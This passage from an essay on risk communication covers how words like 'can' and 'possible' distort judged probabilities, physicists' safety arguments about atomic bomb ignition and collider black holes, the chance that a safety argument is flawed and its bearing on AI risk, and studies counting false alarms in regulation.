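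Perhaps someone who wrote "14 inches" meant "at least 14 inches". On that reading, the rises chosen by the first group had an average chance of about 50 per cent, not far below the 58 per cent people gave. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) tested this explanation with 91 people. Told that a battery would "likely" last 2.5 hours, 70 per cent took this to mean about 2.5 hours, 21 per cent at least 2.5 and 9 per cent at most 2.5. Their interpretation made no reliable difference to the probability they gave. This is incomplete evidence against the explanation because the sentence used "likely" instead of "possible".

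The same researchers found that people don't have a general preference for extreme predictions. They gave 114 British adults the battery graph and a sentence with gaps for an expression of probability and a number of hours. Most people chose the middle value and called it "likely", "expected" or something similar. Only 15 per cent of the usable answers named an extreme value. The researchers discarded over a quarter of the answers as nonsensical, but got similar results when people chose from lists. The preference for extremes therefore seems to depend on particular words, such as "possible", which are the words people use when they argue from mere possibility.

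Overestimation is more general. The people who chose their own words thought their predictions had a 64 per cent chance of coming true, when the true figure was about 30 per cent. In a later experiment with 225 people, some predicted only the most common range of battery life. Their estimates of how many of the tested batteries had lasted that long were correct on average to within about a tenth of a percentage point, which suggests that misreading the graph doesn't explain the overestimation. But when asked for the probability that a battery would last that long, they overestimated it by 38 points. It may therefore be safer to say "about 30 of the 100 batteries we tested" than to give the same result as a probability, at least when there are cases to count.

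People may also repeat extreme claims because they find them interesting. When 93 people ranked three statements about the same batteries, they found "up to 3.5 hours" more interesting than the average of 2.5 hours, but they tended to find the average more useful. A journalist who wants an interesting headline may therefore choose a statement that is less useful to readers making a decision.

### Tact, treatment and side effects

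Listeners sometimes have good reason to hear more than a speaker literally says. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, describes how doctors soften bad news by calling a tumour "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. Patients often recognise the understatement. But someone used to allowing for tact may also hear "probably" when a speaker means "possibly" literally.

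Words for uncertainty can also suggest what to do. Teigen describes an experiment in which people read about a woman considering a new and controversial migraine treatment. Nearly all of them recommended it when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when they read that this was "quite uncertain". Yet people take both phrases to mean a probability of about 30 to 35 per cent. Of those given only a number, 58 per cent recommended it.

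This happens because the two phrases direct attention to different reasons. People asked to explain why something is possible usually give reasons why it would happen, while people asked why it is uncertain give reasons why it wouldn't. Someone who says "it is possible that AI will cure cancer" is therefore inviting listeners to think of ways it could succeed. Someone who says "it is uncertain whether AI will cure cancer" could have the same probability in mind but is inviting them to think of obstacles.

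People can doubt an outcome even when told that it "will" happen. Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, studied dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. People were less willing to choose the killing when they read that the outcomes "will" happen than when they read that the outcomes had a probability of 100 per cent. Some who read "will" apparently allowed for the chance that the sacrifice wouldn't work.

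*Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits* (Filkuková and Teigen, 2012) reports five experiments on products including cosmetics and drugs. People thought that harmful side effects that "can" happen were more common than intended benefits that "can" happen. The difference between harmful and beneficial side effects was smaller. This suggests that people interpret "can" partly by considering the product. If a manufacturer says only that a wrinkle cream "can" remove wrinkles, people may reasonably wonder why it didn't say "will".

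Filkuková and Teigen also compared statements containing "can" with the corresponding statistics. "Can" was generally more persuasive than the statistics when describing benefits and less discouraging when describing harms. Advertisers can therefore gain from using the word for both, as in "can make your skin smoother" and "can cause a rash" on the same packet.

Possibility arguments may exaggerate benefits, but this finding suggests they may also make people worry less about a harm than the evidence warrants. In Hansson's dialogue about smoking, the first speaker replaces "cigarettes can kill" with a statistic. Filkuková and Teigen's result suggests that the statistic is likely to worry people more, as well as being the logically stronger argument. Other statistics may worry people less than a "can" statement would. A reader who takes "AI can cause extinction" to mean a large risk might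 be reassured by an estimate of 1 in 10,000.

### Writing about uncertain outcomes

Official vocabularies are meant to prevent these misunderstandings by assigning each phrase a range of probabilities. In the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, "likely" means 66 to 100 per cent and "unlikely" means 0 to 33 per cent. But "can" and "could" aren't on the scale, and Teigen notes that IPCC reports use them repeatedly. Intelligence reports have the same problem. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues say in *Verbal probabilities* (2019) that readers often ignore numerical guidelines supplied alongside a text.

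The order of words and numbers may matter too. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment that compared "unlikely [20% chance]" with "20% chance [unlikely]". People tended to choose outcomes at or beyond the end of the range when the word came first, but their answers fell fairly evenly on both sides of the correct one when the number came first.

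Teigen recommends describing more than one side of the uncertainty. A scientist might say that an outcome is "likely, but far from certain", or give a range for sea-level rise with its probability and add that a higher or lower rise is possible. He also lists "it cannot be ruled out" among the phrases that other researchers have found too vague to be useful. A company describing a risk from its AI model could therefore replace "the model could help an attacker" with the number of attempts in which it helped, the task it helped with and how serious the help was. If nobody has run such tests, saying so is better than inventing a percentage.

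### The step from impossible to possible

Even when people are given clear numbers, they don't respond to probabilities in proportion. In the paper that introduced prospect theory, a description of how people make risky choices, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979) asked 72 people to choose between 5 pounds for certain and a 1-in-1,000 chance of 5,000. Both have an expected value of 5, but 72 per cent chose the gamble. When the same amounts were losses, 83 per cent preferred a certain loss of 5 to a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. Taking the gamble is like buying a lottery ticket, and accepting the certain loss is like buying insurance. In both cases, most people acted as if the small probability were larger than it was.

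The effect is easiest to see near zero. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman asked 25 graduate students what sure amount of money they would value as much as various chances of winning $100. The typical answer was $14 for a 5 per cent chance and $25 for a 25 per cent chance. The first 5 percentage points were therefore worth $14, and the next 20 only $11 more. Tversky and Craig Fox (1995) found a similar *possibility effect* when people bet on sports results and temperatures without being given any probabilities.

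This may explain why so much argument about new technologies is about whether a disaster is possible at all. Persuading people to raise their estimate of its probability from 0 to 5 per cent may change their behaviour more than persuading them to raise it from 25 to 45 per cent, although the second change would matter four times as much in a decision based on expected value.

The findings of the 1979 paper have held up fairly well. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated many of its questions in 2020 with 4,098 people in 19 countries and found broadly the same pattern, although the effects were often weaker. But in these experiments, people usually read descriptions of the gambles. When Ralph Hertwig and colleagues let people learn about gambles by trying them repeatedly in a 2004 study, people chose as if rare outcomes were *less* likely than they were, partly because many had tried the gambles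 too few times to see the rare outcome. People may therefore worry too much about a disaster they have read that an unbuilt technology could cause, and too little after using the technology for a year without trouble.

Strong emotions may make people even less sensitive to probability. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) asked students how much they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1 per cent chance of the shock and $10 for a 99 per cent chance. When the risk was losing $20 instead, the typical answers were $1 and $18. Sunstein called this insensitivity *probability neglect* and argued that fear of vivid dangers such as terrorism can lead governments to regulate too much. If he is right, a person who imagines human extinction may react almost as strongly to a tiny chance of it as to a large one.

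Rottenstreich and Hsee's evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. In another of their experiments, 40 students chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. Most took the money when both were certain, but most preferred the kiss when each had a 1 per cent chance. Many Labs 2, a replication project published in 2018, repeated this experiment with about 7,000 people and didn't find the effect. The project didn't repeat the shock experiment, so that result may still be right, but it would be rash to base a theory of public fear on it.

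### Imagining an event and splitting it up

Describing an event in detail can make it seem more likely, even if the description contains no new evidence. Before the American presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. People thought a candidate was more likely to win if they had imagined him winning, Carroll reported in 1978. An election has only a few plausible outcomes, and everyone had heard of both candidates. A scenario about an unfamiliar technology might have a larger effect, because readers have fewer alternatives in mind, but this experiment can't show that.

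Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) studied how probability estimates change when people judge the parts of an event separately. They asked 120 Stanford students about the causes of death in the United States. Students who judged "unnatural causes" as one category gave it an average probability of 32 per cent. Others judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately, and gave them 32, 10 and 11 per cent, a total of 53. The true figure was about 8 per cent. Splitting natural causes also raised the estimate, from 58 to 73 per cent, although in this case the higher figure was closer to the truth.

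Splitting a scenario into stages can make an estimate of its probability too low, as critics of the multiple-stage method point out, but splitting an outcome into alternative routes can make the estimate too high. A report that lists fifteen ways for AI to cause a catastrophe may therefore raise readers' estimates even if they already knew that there were many ways. A list of fifteen diseases AI might cure could likewise raise their hopes. However, Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that mentioning unusual examples can lower the estimate for a whole category. People gave a lower probability for death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" than for death from "disease", apparently because the examples distracted them from heart disease and cancer.

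Experts make this kind of mistake too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the political psychologist Philip Tetlock described scenario exercises in which specialists considered different futures for countries such as Canada. Exactly one of the futures had to happen, so the probabilities should have added up to 1, but after the specialists had thought through the scenarios in detail, theirs added up to more. Suppose someone gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 to a country staying united, splitting peacefully and splitting violently. Each number might look reasonable, but they add up to 1.3, so at least one must be too high.

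Tetlock found that the effect was stronger among experts who drew on many ideas than among those who relied on one big theory. This complicates the advice to keep an open mind, because people who readily imagine many futures may find too many of them convincing. A fairly simple remedy is for anyone who estimates the probability of an AI disaster after reading a detailed scenario to also estimate the probabilities of the alternatives, including uneventful ones, and check that all the probabilities add up to 1.

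### Do warnings about AI extinction distract people?

Nordmann argued that speculation uses up scarce ethical concern. Critics of warnings about AI extinction similarly claim that these warnings distract the public from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in three preregistered survey experiments, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They showed people news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits.

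Headlines about catastrophe made respondents more concerned about catastrophic risks but not less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more to begin with. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and move some of it from one danger to another.

It is weaker evidence about Nordmann's own complaint, which concerned how ethicists spend their time. Worrying about two things is easier than finding time to work on both. A minister, for example, could become more concerned about both kinds of harm and still have only enough staff to work on one. To test for that kind of distraction, researchers would have to look at budgets, agendas and laws as well as survey answers.

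The experiments also didn't compare "AI could cause a catastrophe" with a numerical estimate of the same risk, so it's unclear how much of the effect came from the language of possibility. Most of the other research involved students or members of online panels, who judged batteries, jeans or small bets and had little reason to investigate. Officials can ask follow-up questions and consult specialists, which might correct a misleading "can", but Tetlock's results suggest that expertise alone is not enough protection. A useful experiment would give some officials a warning that a model "could help someone make a biological weapon", give others the measured results behind the warning, and ask both groups which precautions they would pay for.

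## Catastrophes that physicists tried to rule out

Physicists have twice answered a warning that an experiment could destroy the world with a calculation, first for the atomic bomb and then for particle colliders. Both calculations gave far better grounds for confidence than the absence of proof of danger. But critics found mistakes in some of the collider arguments, and those mistakes show how much an estimate of a very small probability depends on the reasoning behind it.

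### Setting fire to the air

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. It needs great heat because nuclei repel each other and only fast ones get close enough to join. In 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later led the Los Alamos laboratory, told the physicist Arthur Compton that an atomic bomb might be hot enough to fuse the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the sea. The heat from each reaction might start others until the whole atmosphere burned. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, because German scientists might build a bomb first, the two men decided to continue and to try to quantify the risk as they went.

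Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the case against ignition in a Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602). They finished it in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test, but other physicists at Los Alamos had done similar calculations during the war.

Their argument compares gains and losses of energy. A fire spreads only if the burning region produces heat faster than it loses it.

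1. *Gains.* Nitrogen nuclei collide and fuse. Nobody had measured how often this happens, so the three physicists assumed that nuclei react about as often as their size allows. They also chose a high figure for the energy that each reaction releases.
2. *Losses.* The fast nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give it off as radiation. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes.
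3. *Balance.* At every temperature they considered, the losses were greater than the gains, so the burning air would cool and the reaction would die out.

At around 100 billion degrees, the air would lose less than three times as much energy as it gained, a small margin that the physicists found disquieting. But only a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far larger than any then under consideration, could heat enough air to that temperature. Even then, the escaping radiation would collide with hot electrons and carry off still more energy.

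Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They admitted that the air might burn in some more complicated way they had not analysed, and they wanted more work on the problem because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. They also noted that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still spread enough radioactive contamination to cause a worldwide catastrophe. In October 1945, Teller had told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts.

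Bethe (1946) gave the public a simpler version. Hans Bethe had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. He explained that a bomb has to heat its own casing and other inert parts, so the air or water around it reaches only about a million degrees, compared with 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Even at 20 million degrees, the most probable reactions would produce too little heat to replace the losses, by a factor of at least 10²⁶. (Stars keep burning because their radiation takes so long to get out.)

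Bethe also used the stars as a natural experiment, since they contain all the elements common in air and water. If those elements reacted readily at the temperatures inside stars, the stars would already have used them up. He treated this only as supplementary evidence, because physicists' estimates of those temperatures also relied on theory.

In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory calculated what it would take to ignite the sea. The sea would need about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it contains, and the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons, roughly 400,000 times that of the largest bomb ever exploded.

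### The "three in a million" figure

About three in a million was the highest chance of destroying the Earth that Compton would accept, but many accounts of the first bomb test report it as the physicists' estimate. The figure comes from a magazine article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after talking to Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the article as saying that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, but "calculation proved the figures slightly less". The estimate itself is not stated.

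It is doubtful that any such estimate existed. The physicist Adrian Kent points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that LA-602 contains no probability of catastrophe and no basis for deriving one. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent still thinks Compton probably said it, since Compton never corrected Buck's account. If so, Compton was willing to accept a risk equivalent to about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people.

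The number changed as people repeated it. In 1975, the radiation physicist Horace Dudley cited it as the calculated probability of disaster. An addendum to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as "one in three million", which is one-ninth as large.

Bethe told Dudley that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". This is a claim about physical possibility, and Bethe had excellent reasons for it. But someone who accepts that ignition is either possible or impossible can still be unsure which, and can express that doubt as a probability. Compton's figure makes more sense as a measure of how far he trusted the physicists than as a result of their calculations.

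### Black holes and strange matter

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva smash particles together at almost the speed of light. Before each started, some people feared it would create something that could destroy the Earth. One candidate was a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. It might turn every nucleus it touched into more strange matter. Another was a microscopic black hole that would swallow the planet from the inside.

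*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes the physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson on the four conditions for a strangelet disaster: strangelets must exist, they must be reasonably stable, they must have a negative charge, and the collider must be able to make them. Glashow and Wilson found the first condition conceivable and the others unlikely. But they thought that no number of "unlikelies" could calm fears of losing the whole planet, so evidence from nature was important.

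That evidence came from cosmic rays, the fast particles that constantly arrive from space. In its simplest form, the argument has four steps.

1. Some cosmic rays hit the Earth so hard that the energy available for making new particles is above 100 trillion electronvolts (TeV). The LHC was designed to reach 14.
2. Nature has therefore already made anything that the LHC could make, not only on the Earth but also on the Moon and the stars.
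3. If any of these products could destroy the body in which it formed, many planets and stars would have disappeared over billions of years.
4. The Earth, the Moon and the stars are still here, so the products must be harmless or extremely rare.

This argument fails to account for speed. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so whatever they produce keeps moving forward very fast. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so whatever they produce may be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it.

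*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) examines what the survival of the Earth and Sun shows about the safety of such black holes. An electrically charged black hole produced by a cosmic ray would lose energy to the matter around it. The Earth could stop one with a mass of up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun could stop heavier ones, so the survival of the Earth and Sun is good evidence that charged black holes are safe. A neutral black hole would hit only about one particle on its way through the Earth and fly out the other side. The Earth's survival is therefore almost no evidence of what a slow, neutral black hole would do if it stayed inside the Earth.

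Most physicists thought this didn't matter, because theory predicts that such a tiny black hole would evaporate almost instantly by giving off *Hawking radiation*. But nobody had observed a black hole do this. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute, describes how doubts raised by the physicist William Unruh weakened the LHC's 2003 safety study. In 2007, CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, set up a new group to review the question. Most of the group's members worked at CERN, and CERN did not present it as independent.

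### The answer from dense stars

The group's report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), again found no danger. For strangelets, it could now use measurements from RHIC, which had been running since 2000 and whose results suggested that the LHC was unlikely to produce them. For black holes, the most detailed argument was Giddings and Mangano's. They assumed, against their own view, that black holes don't evaporate and that they quickly lose their charge. They then looked for objects dense enough to stop a fast, neutral black hole, and found white dwarfs, which pack about the mass of the Sun into the volume of the Earth, and neutron stars, which are even denser.

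The LHC could make black holes only if gravity is much stronger at very short distances than physicists normally assume, as it is in some theories with extra dimensions of space. These theories disagree about the distance at which gravity returns to its normal strength. Giddings and Mangano covered the range with two arguments:

- If the distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow so slowly that the solar system would reach the end of its natural life first.
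- If the distance is more than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made similar black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars and destroyed them. But astronomers know of such stars that have lasted a billion years or more.

Together, the two arguments cover every distance, and they overlap between 1.5 and 20 nanometres. Wherever Giddings and Mangano were unsure of a quantity, they used the least reassuring value. For example, they assumed that a black hole would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in a star. They didn't need to know what happens inside a black hole, because a tiny one can become dangerous only by pulling in matter from distances much larger than itself, where physicists have tested the relevant laws well.

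This result applies only to the LHC. When physicists proposed a 100 TeV collider, *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) repeated the analysis at that energy. Bethe had similarly said that any improved bomb would need its own safety calculation before a test.

### When a small number is not small enough

Kent mainly criticized the earlier arguments about strangelets at RHIC. In 1999, two groups of physicists used evidence from nature to calculate upper bounds on the risk. Arnon Dar and colleagues relied on the observed rate of exploding stars, and their main bound was 2 in 100 million over RHIC's planned ten years. Wit Busza and colleagues relied on the survival of the Moon. Their revised bounds ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on their assumptions.

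Kent multiplied these bounds by a world population of 6 billion to get expected deaths. Dar's main bound allows up to 120, and Busza's weakest allows up to 60,000. Kent doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. His multiplication is the ordinary expected-value calculation, although the leader of CERN's panel called it "absurd". Someone averse to risk would want an even lower bound.

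Both groups had also described their results too favourably. Dar's group wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But their bound works out at 2 in a billion per year, which means that the Earth could still be likely to be destroyed within that time. Busza's group said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent objected.

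The Moon's survival was also weaker evidence than it appeared. Busza's bounds assumed a level of danger at which cosmic rays would have produced an average of one deadly strangelet on the Moon during its lifetime. At that level, the Moon would still have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving. A bound with 95 per cent confidence would be about three times higher.

None of this shows that RHIC was dangerous. An upper bound is compatible with a risk of zero, and Busza's group thought that theory alone was enough to dismiss the danger. Theory and the evidence from nature can also support each other. If theory leaves only a 1-in-1,000 chance that dangerous strangelets are possible, Dar's figure of 120 expected deaths falls to 0.12. Kent accepts that such a combination might be convincing, but warns that the evidence from nature relies on some of the same theory, so an error could affect both.

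Another problem is that nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet, as Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, five years after RHIC began running. Even if such disasters were common, everyone alive to consider the question would be on a planet that had escaped them. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using estimates of when planets form and still found a risk below 1 in a trillion per year. Evidence from distant white dwarfs is less vulnerable to this objection, because people on Earth could survive to notice if such stars were missing.

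### The chance that the argument is wrong

The strangelet argument had a flaw that its authors and reviewers missed. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to allow for such flaws. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives P(X | A), the probability of X if A is true, but a decision-maker needs P(X), the probability of X whether or not A is true.

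A catastrophe can happen in two ways that exclude each other: the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway, or the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens. The probability of each is the chance of being in that situation times the risk in that situation. Adding the two gives:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion, its argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 10,000 if it were. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe still happens is 0.999 × 1 in a billion, or almost exactly 1 in a billion. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10 million. The total risk is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure. If a refined calculation lowered the reported figure to 1 in a trillion,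 the total would hardly change.

An extremely small probability estimate may be worth little. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Almost all the remaining risk would then come from the possibility that the reasoning behind the estimate was wrong.

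Ord and colleagues think a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, optimistic. One analysis of medical journals estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the best ones. Dar's group needed about 30 steps for its strangelet argument, and even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one error.

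Ord and colleagues divide errors into three kinds. A *calculation* can be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another was written for metric ones. A *model* can leave something out. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected reactions in one form of lithium. A *theory* can be inadequate. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its actual age, before anyone knew that radioactivity supplied heat.

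The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the argument is flawed. The table keeps the report's figure at 1 in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so discovering an error in a safety report doesn't make disaster likely. Ord and colleagues nevertheless thought that the LHC's defenders needed a further argument. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold simply to assume this. A physicist could reply that the chance would still be very low, because even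 if the dense-star argument failed, there would remain a strong case that any black holes would evaporate.

That reply works because the LHC review gave several arguments for safety, each meant to hold if the one before it fails. Black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep their charge, so the Earth or the Sun would have stopped the ones made by cosmic rays. If they lose their charge, the evidence from dense stars still applies. If two arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed and their flaws are independent, both fail only one time in a million. In the worked example, this would reduce the total risk to about 1.1 in a billion. But if a flaw in the first argument came with a flaw in the second one time in ten, the total would be about 11 in a billion. A second argument therefore helps most when it uses different assumptions. Kent's companion paper, *Problems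 with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, also recommends appointing a separate team to look for flaws.

Ord and colleagues argue that this formula would not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove with certainty that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They say there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do so, so the imaginable disasters from dropping it and from not dropping it cancel out, as they do for the old lady crossing the road. Colliders were different because physicists had described specific ways they might cause harm.

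### Why AI is harder to bound

Physicists could put bounds on these dangers because they knew the relevant laws well enough to calculate what would happen under the worst assumptions, and because similar events had already happened in nature. Both kinds of evidence came from conditions at least as extreme as the ones that worried people. The centres of stars are hotter than the air around an atomic bomb, and the strongest cosmic rays have more energy than the LHC's beams.

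There are no comparable laws for predicting what an AI system will do. Physics limits how much computing a data centre can do, but not what a system will do with it, and nobody can calculate an advanced model's behaviour as physicists calculated the heat loss from burning nitrogen. People can also change the risk from AI by misusing it or defending against it, whereas nitrogen always behaves the same way.

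There is also no natural experiment with superintelligence. AI systems already in use provide evidence about their own dangers, but they are less capable than the systems people fear. It is as if physicists had to judge the LHC using only cosmic rays weaker than its beams. Tests can sometimes bound a narrower danger, such as how much a particular model helps with one dangerous laboratory task, but such a bound falls far short of covering every route to catastrophe.

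Price considers the objection that there are no objective probabilities for AI disasters. He replies that AI differs from other risks only in degree. The *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials of their rocket seals either, and decision-makers often have to rely on imprecise, disputed expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason not to wait for a bound like the LHC's before deciding what to do about AI, but the experts' figures are still imprecise.

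The flawed-argument formula is still useful for AI, where the chance of a flaw is probably much higher than 1 in 1,000. Suppose an argument puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 in a million, but there is a 1-in-5 chance that it is flawed, in which case the risk would be 1 in 100. The total risk is then about 1 in 500. The correction can also lower an estimate. Suppose an argument puts the risk at 90 per cent, but is as likely to be flawed as sound, and the risk would be 2 per cent if it were flawed. The total is then 46 per cent. The same correction applies to an argument that AI is 90 per cent likely to cure a disease.

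## How often past warnings and reassurances proved wrong

Physicists could use a calculation to answer the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but most warnings about technology concern things that nobody can calculate. Another way to judge such warnings is by how often earlier ones proved right. About one in twenty warnings were false alarms in one of the two best-known counts, and about four in ten in the other. The figures differ mainly because the researchers counted different things.

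### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of the precautionary principle often say that it leads governments to regulate dangers that don't exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner tested this claim in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They judged only four of these to be genuine false alarms. Hansen and Tickner gave a fuller account in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013).

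The researchers counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a regulator had taken mandatory action, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label, and later research had shown with at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the suspected risk did not exist. For that evidence, they looked first at reviews by international scientific bodies, then at reviews by national bodies, and then at journal articles. Their full list divides as follows.

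| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Long-term use of mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

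Acid rain is on the list because some critics wrote that it posed little or no threat to American forests. A federal research programme reported in 1996 that most forests showed no known damage, but that acid rain had harmed spruce and fir forests high in the eastern mountains. Nitrites protect meat against botulism but can form chemicals that cause cancer. In 1978, American regulators ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical to hinder the formation of these carcinogens. Hansen and Tickner reasonably call this good management of two risks.

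Only two of the four genuine false alarms, those over saccharin and food irradiation, involved a danger from technology. In 1971, the US Department of Agriculture expected a maize disease to ruin the harvest again and had farmers plant more than they needed. In 1976, the government began vaccinating the whole country against a swine flu epidemic that never came. In 1977, it required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats through a mechanism that seems not to matter in humans. And for years the Food and Drug Administration was reluctant to let companies kill germs in food with radiation.

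A warning that proves wrong can still have been a good reason to act. The swine flu plan began after twelve soldiers fell ill at a base in New Jersey and one died. The virus resembled the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million for vaccines. The pandemic of 1968, much milder than that of 1918, had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If the vaccine had been certain to prevent another pandemic like that of 1968, it would have been worth the money as long as the chance of such a pandemic was above about 3.5 per cent.

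The plan also did harm that this sum leaves out. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials stopped the programme. By then they had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that was more common among the vaccinated, and six of those patients had died. One adviser had proposed making the vaccine but storing it until the flu reappeared. Officials feared that they could not then distribute it in time, but the advisory committee never properly discussed his idea. The programme's main fault may have been the failure to properly consider this more limited precaution, rather than the decision to take the warning seriously.

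### Why four in 88 is not the failure rate of warnings

The count of four false alarms depends heavily on the 32 unresolved cases. If later research cleared half of them, and regulators had acted in each of those, the count would rise to 20. Hansen and Tickner regarded another 32 cases as settled one way or the other, and 4 of these, or one in eight, were false alarms.

Showing that a risk doesn't exist is also much harder than finding some sign that it does. Hansen and Tickner themselves mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" category. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) praised the idea of checking the record of precaution but argued that the review had called many highly uncertain risks real. For example, Cox said it had treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values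 and disputed statistical associations as known causes. Cox argued that under such criteria, even a risk that doesn't exist can be classified as real.

Many critics were making a different complaint. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* includes cases in which people exaggerated a very small risk or ignored a product's benefits. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion and prevents one death. Most critics would call it over-regulation, but it isn't a false alarm under the review's definition because the danger was real.

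Counting only the alarms that led to regulation makes sense for judging whether governments overreact, but less sense for judging whether to believe a warning. Such a count would omit the false warning that the MMR vaccine causes autism. No government banned the vaccine, but many British parents refused it after the scare.

The sociologist Allan Mazur counted warnings whether or not a regulator had acted. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes how he took 31 public controversies about technology from 1948 to 1971, which another researcher had collected in the 1970s, and judged whether the warnings were valid using what had been learned in the generation since. He found 18 valid and 13 not, so about 42 per cent were false. Warnings were more often right when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from officials or campaigners.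 Warnings that got more publicity were no more or less likely to be right. These patterns are plausible, but 31 cases are few, and there are exceptions, such as Rachel Carson's warning about the dangers of the pesticide DDT, which she made as a writer rather than as a research scientist.

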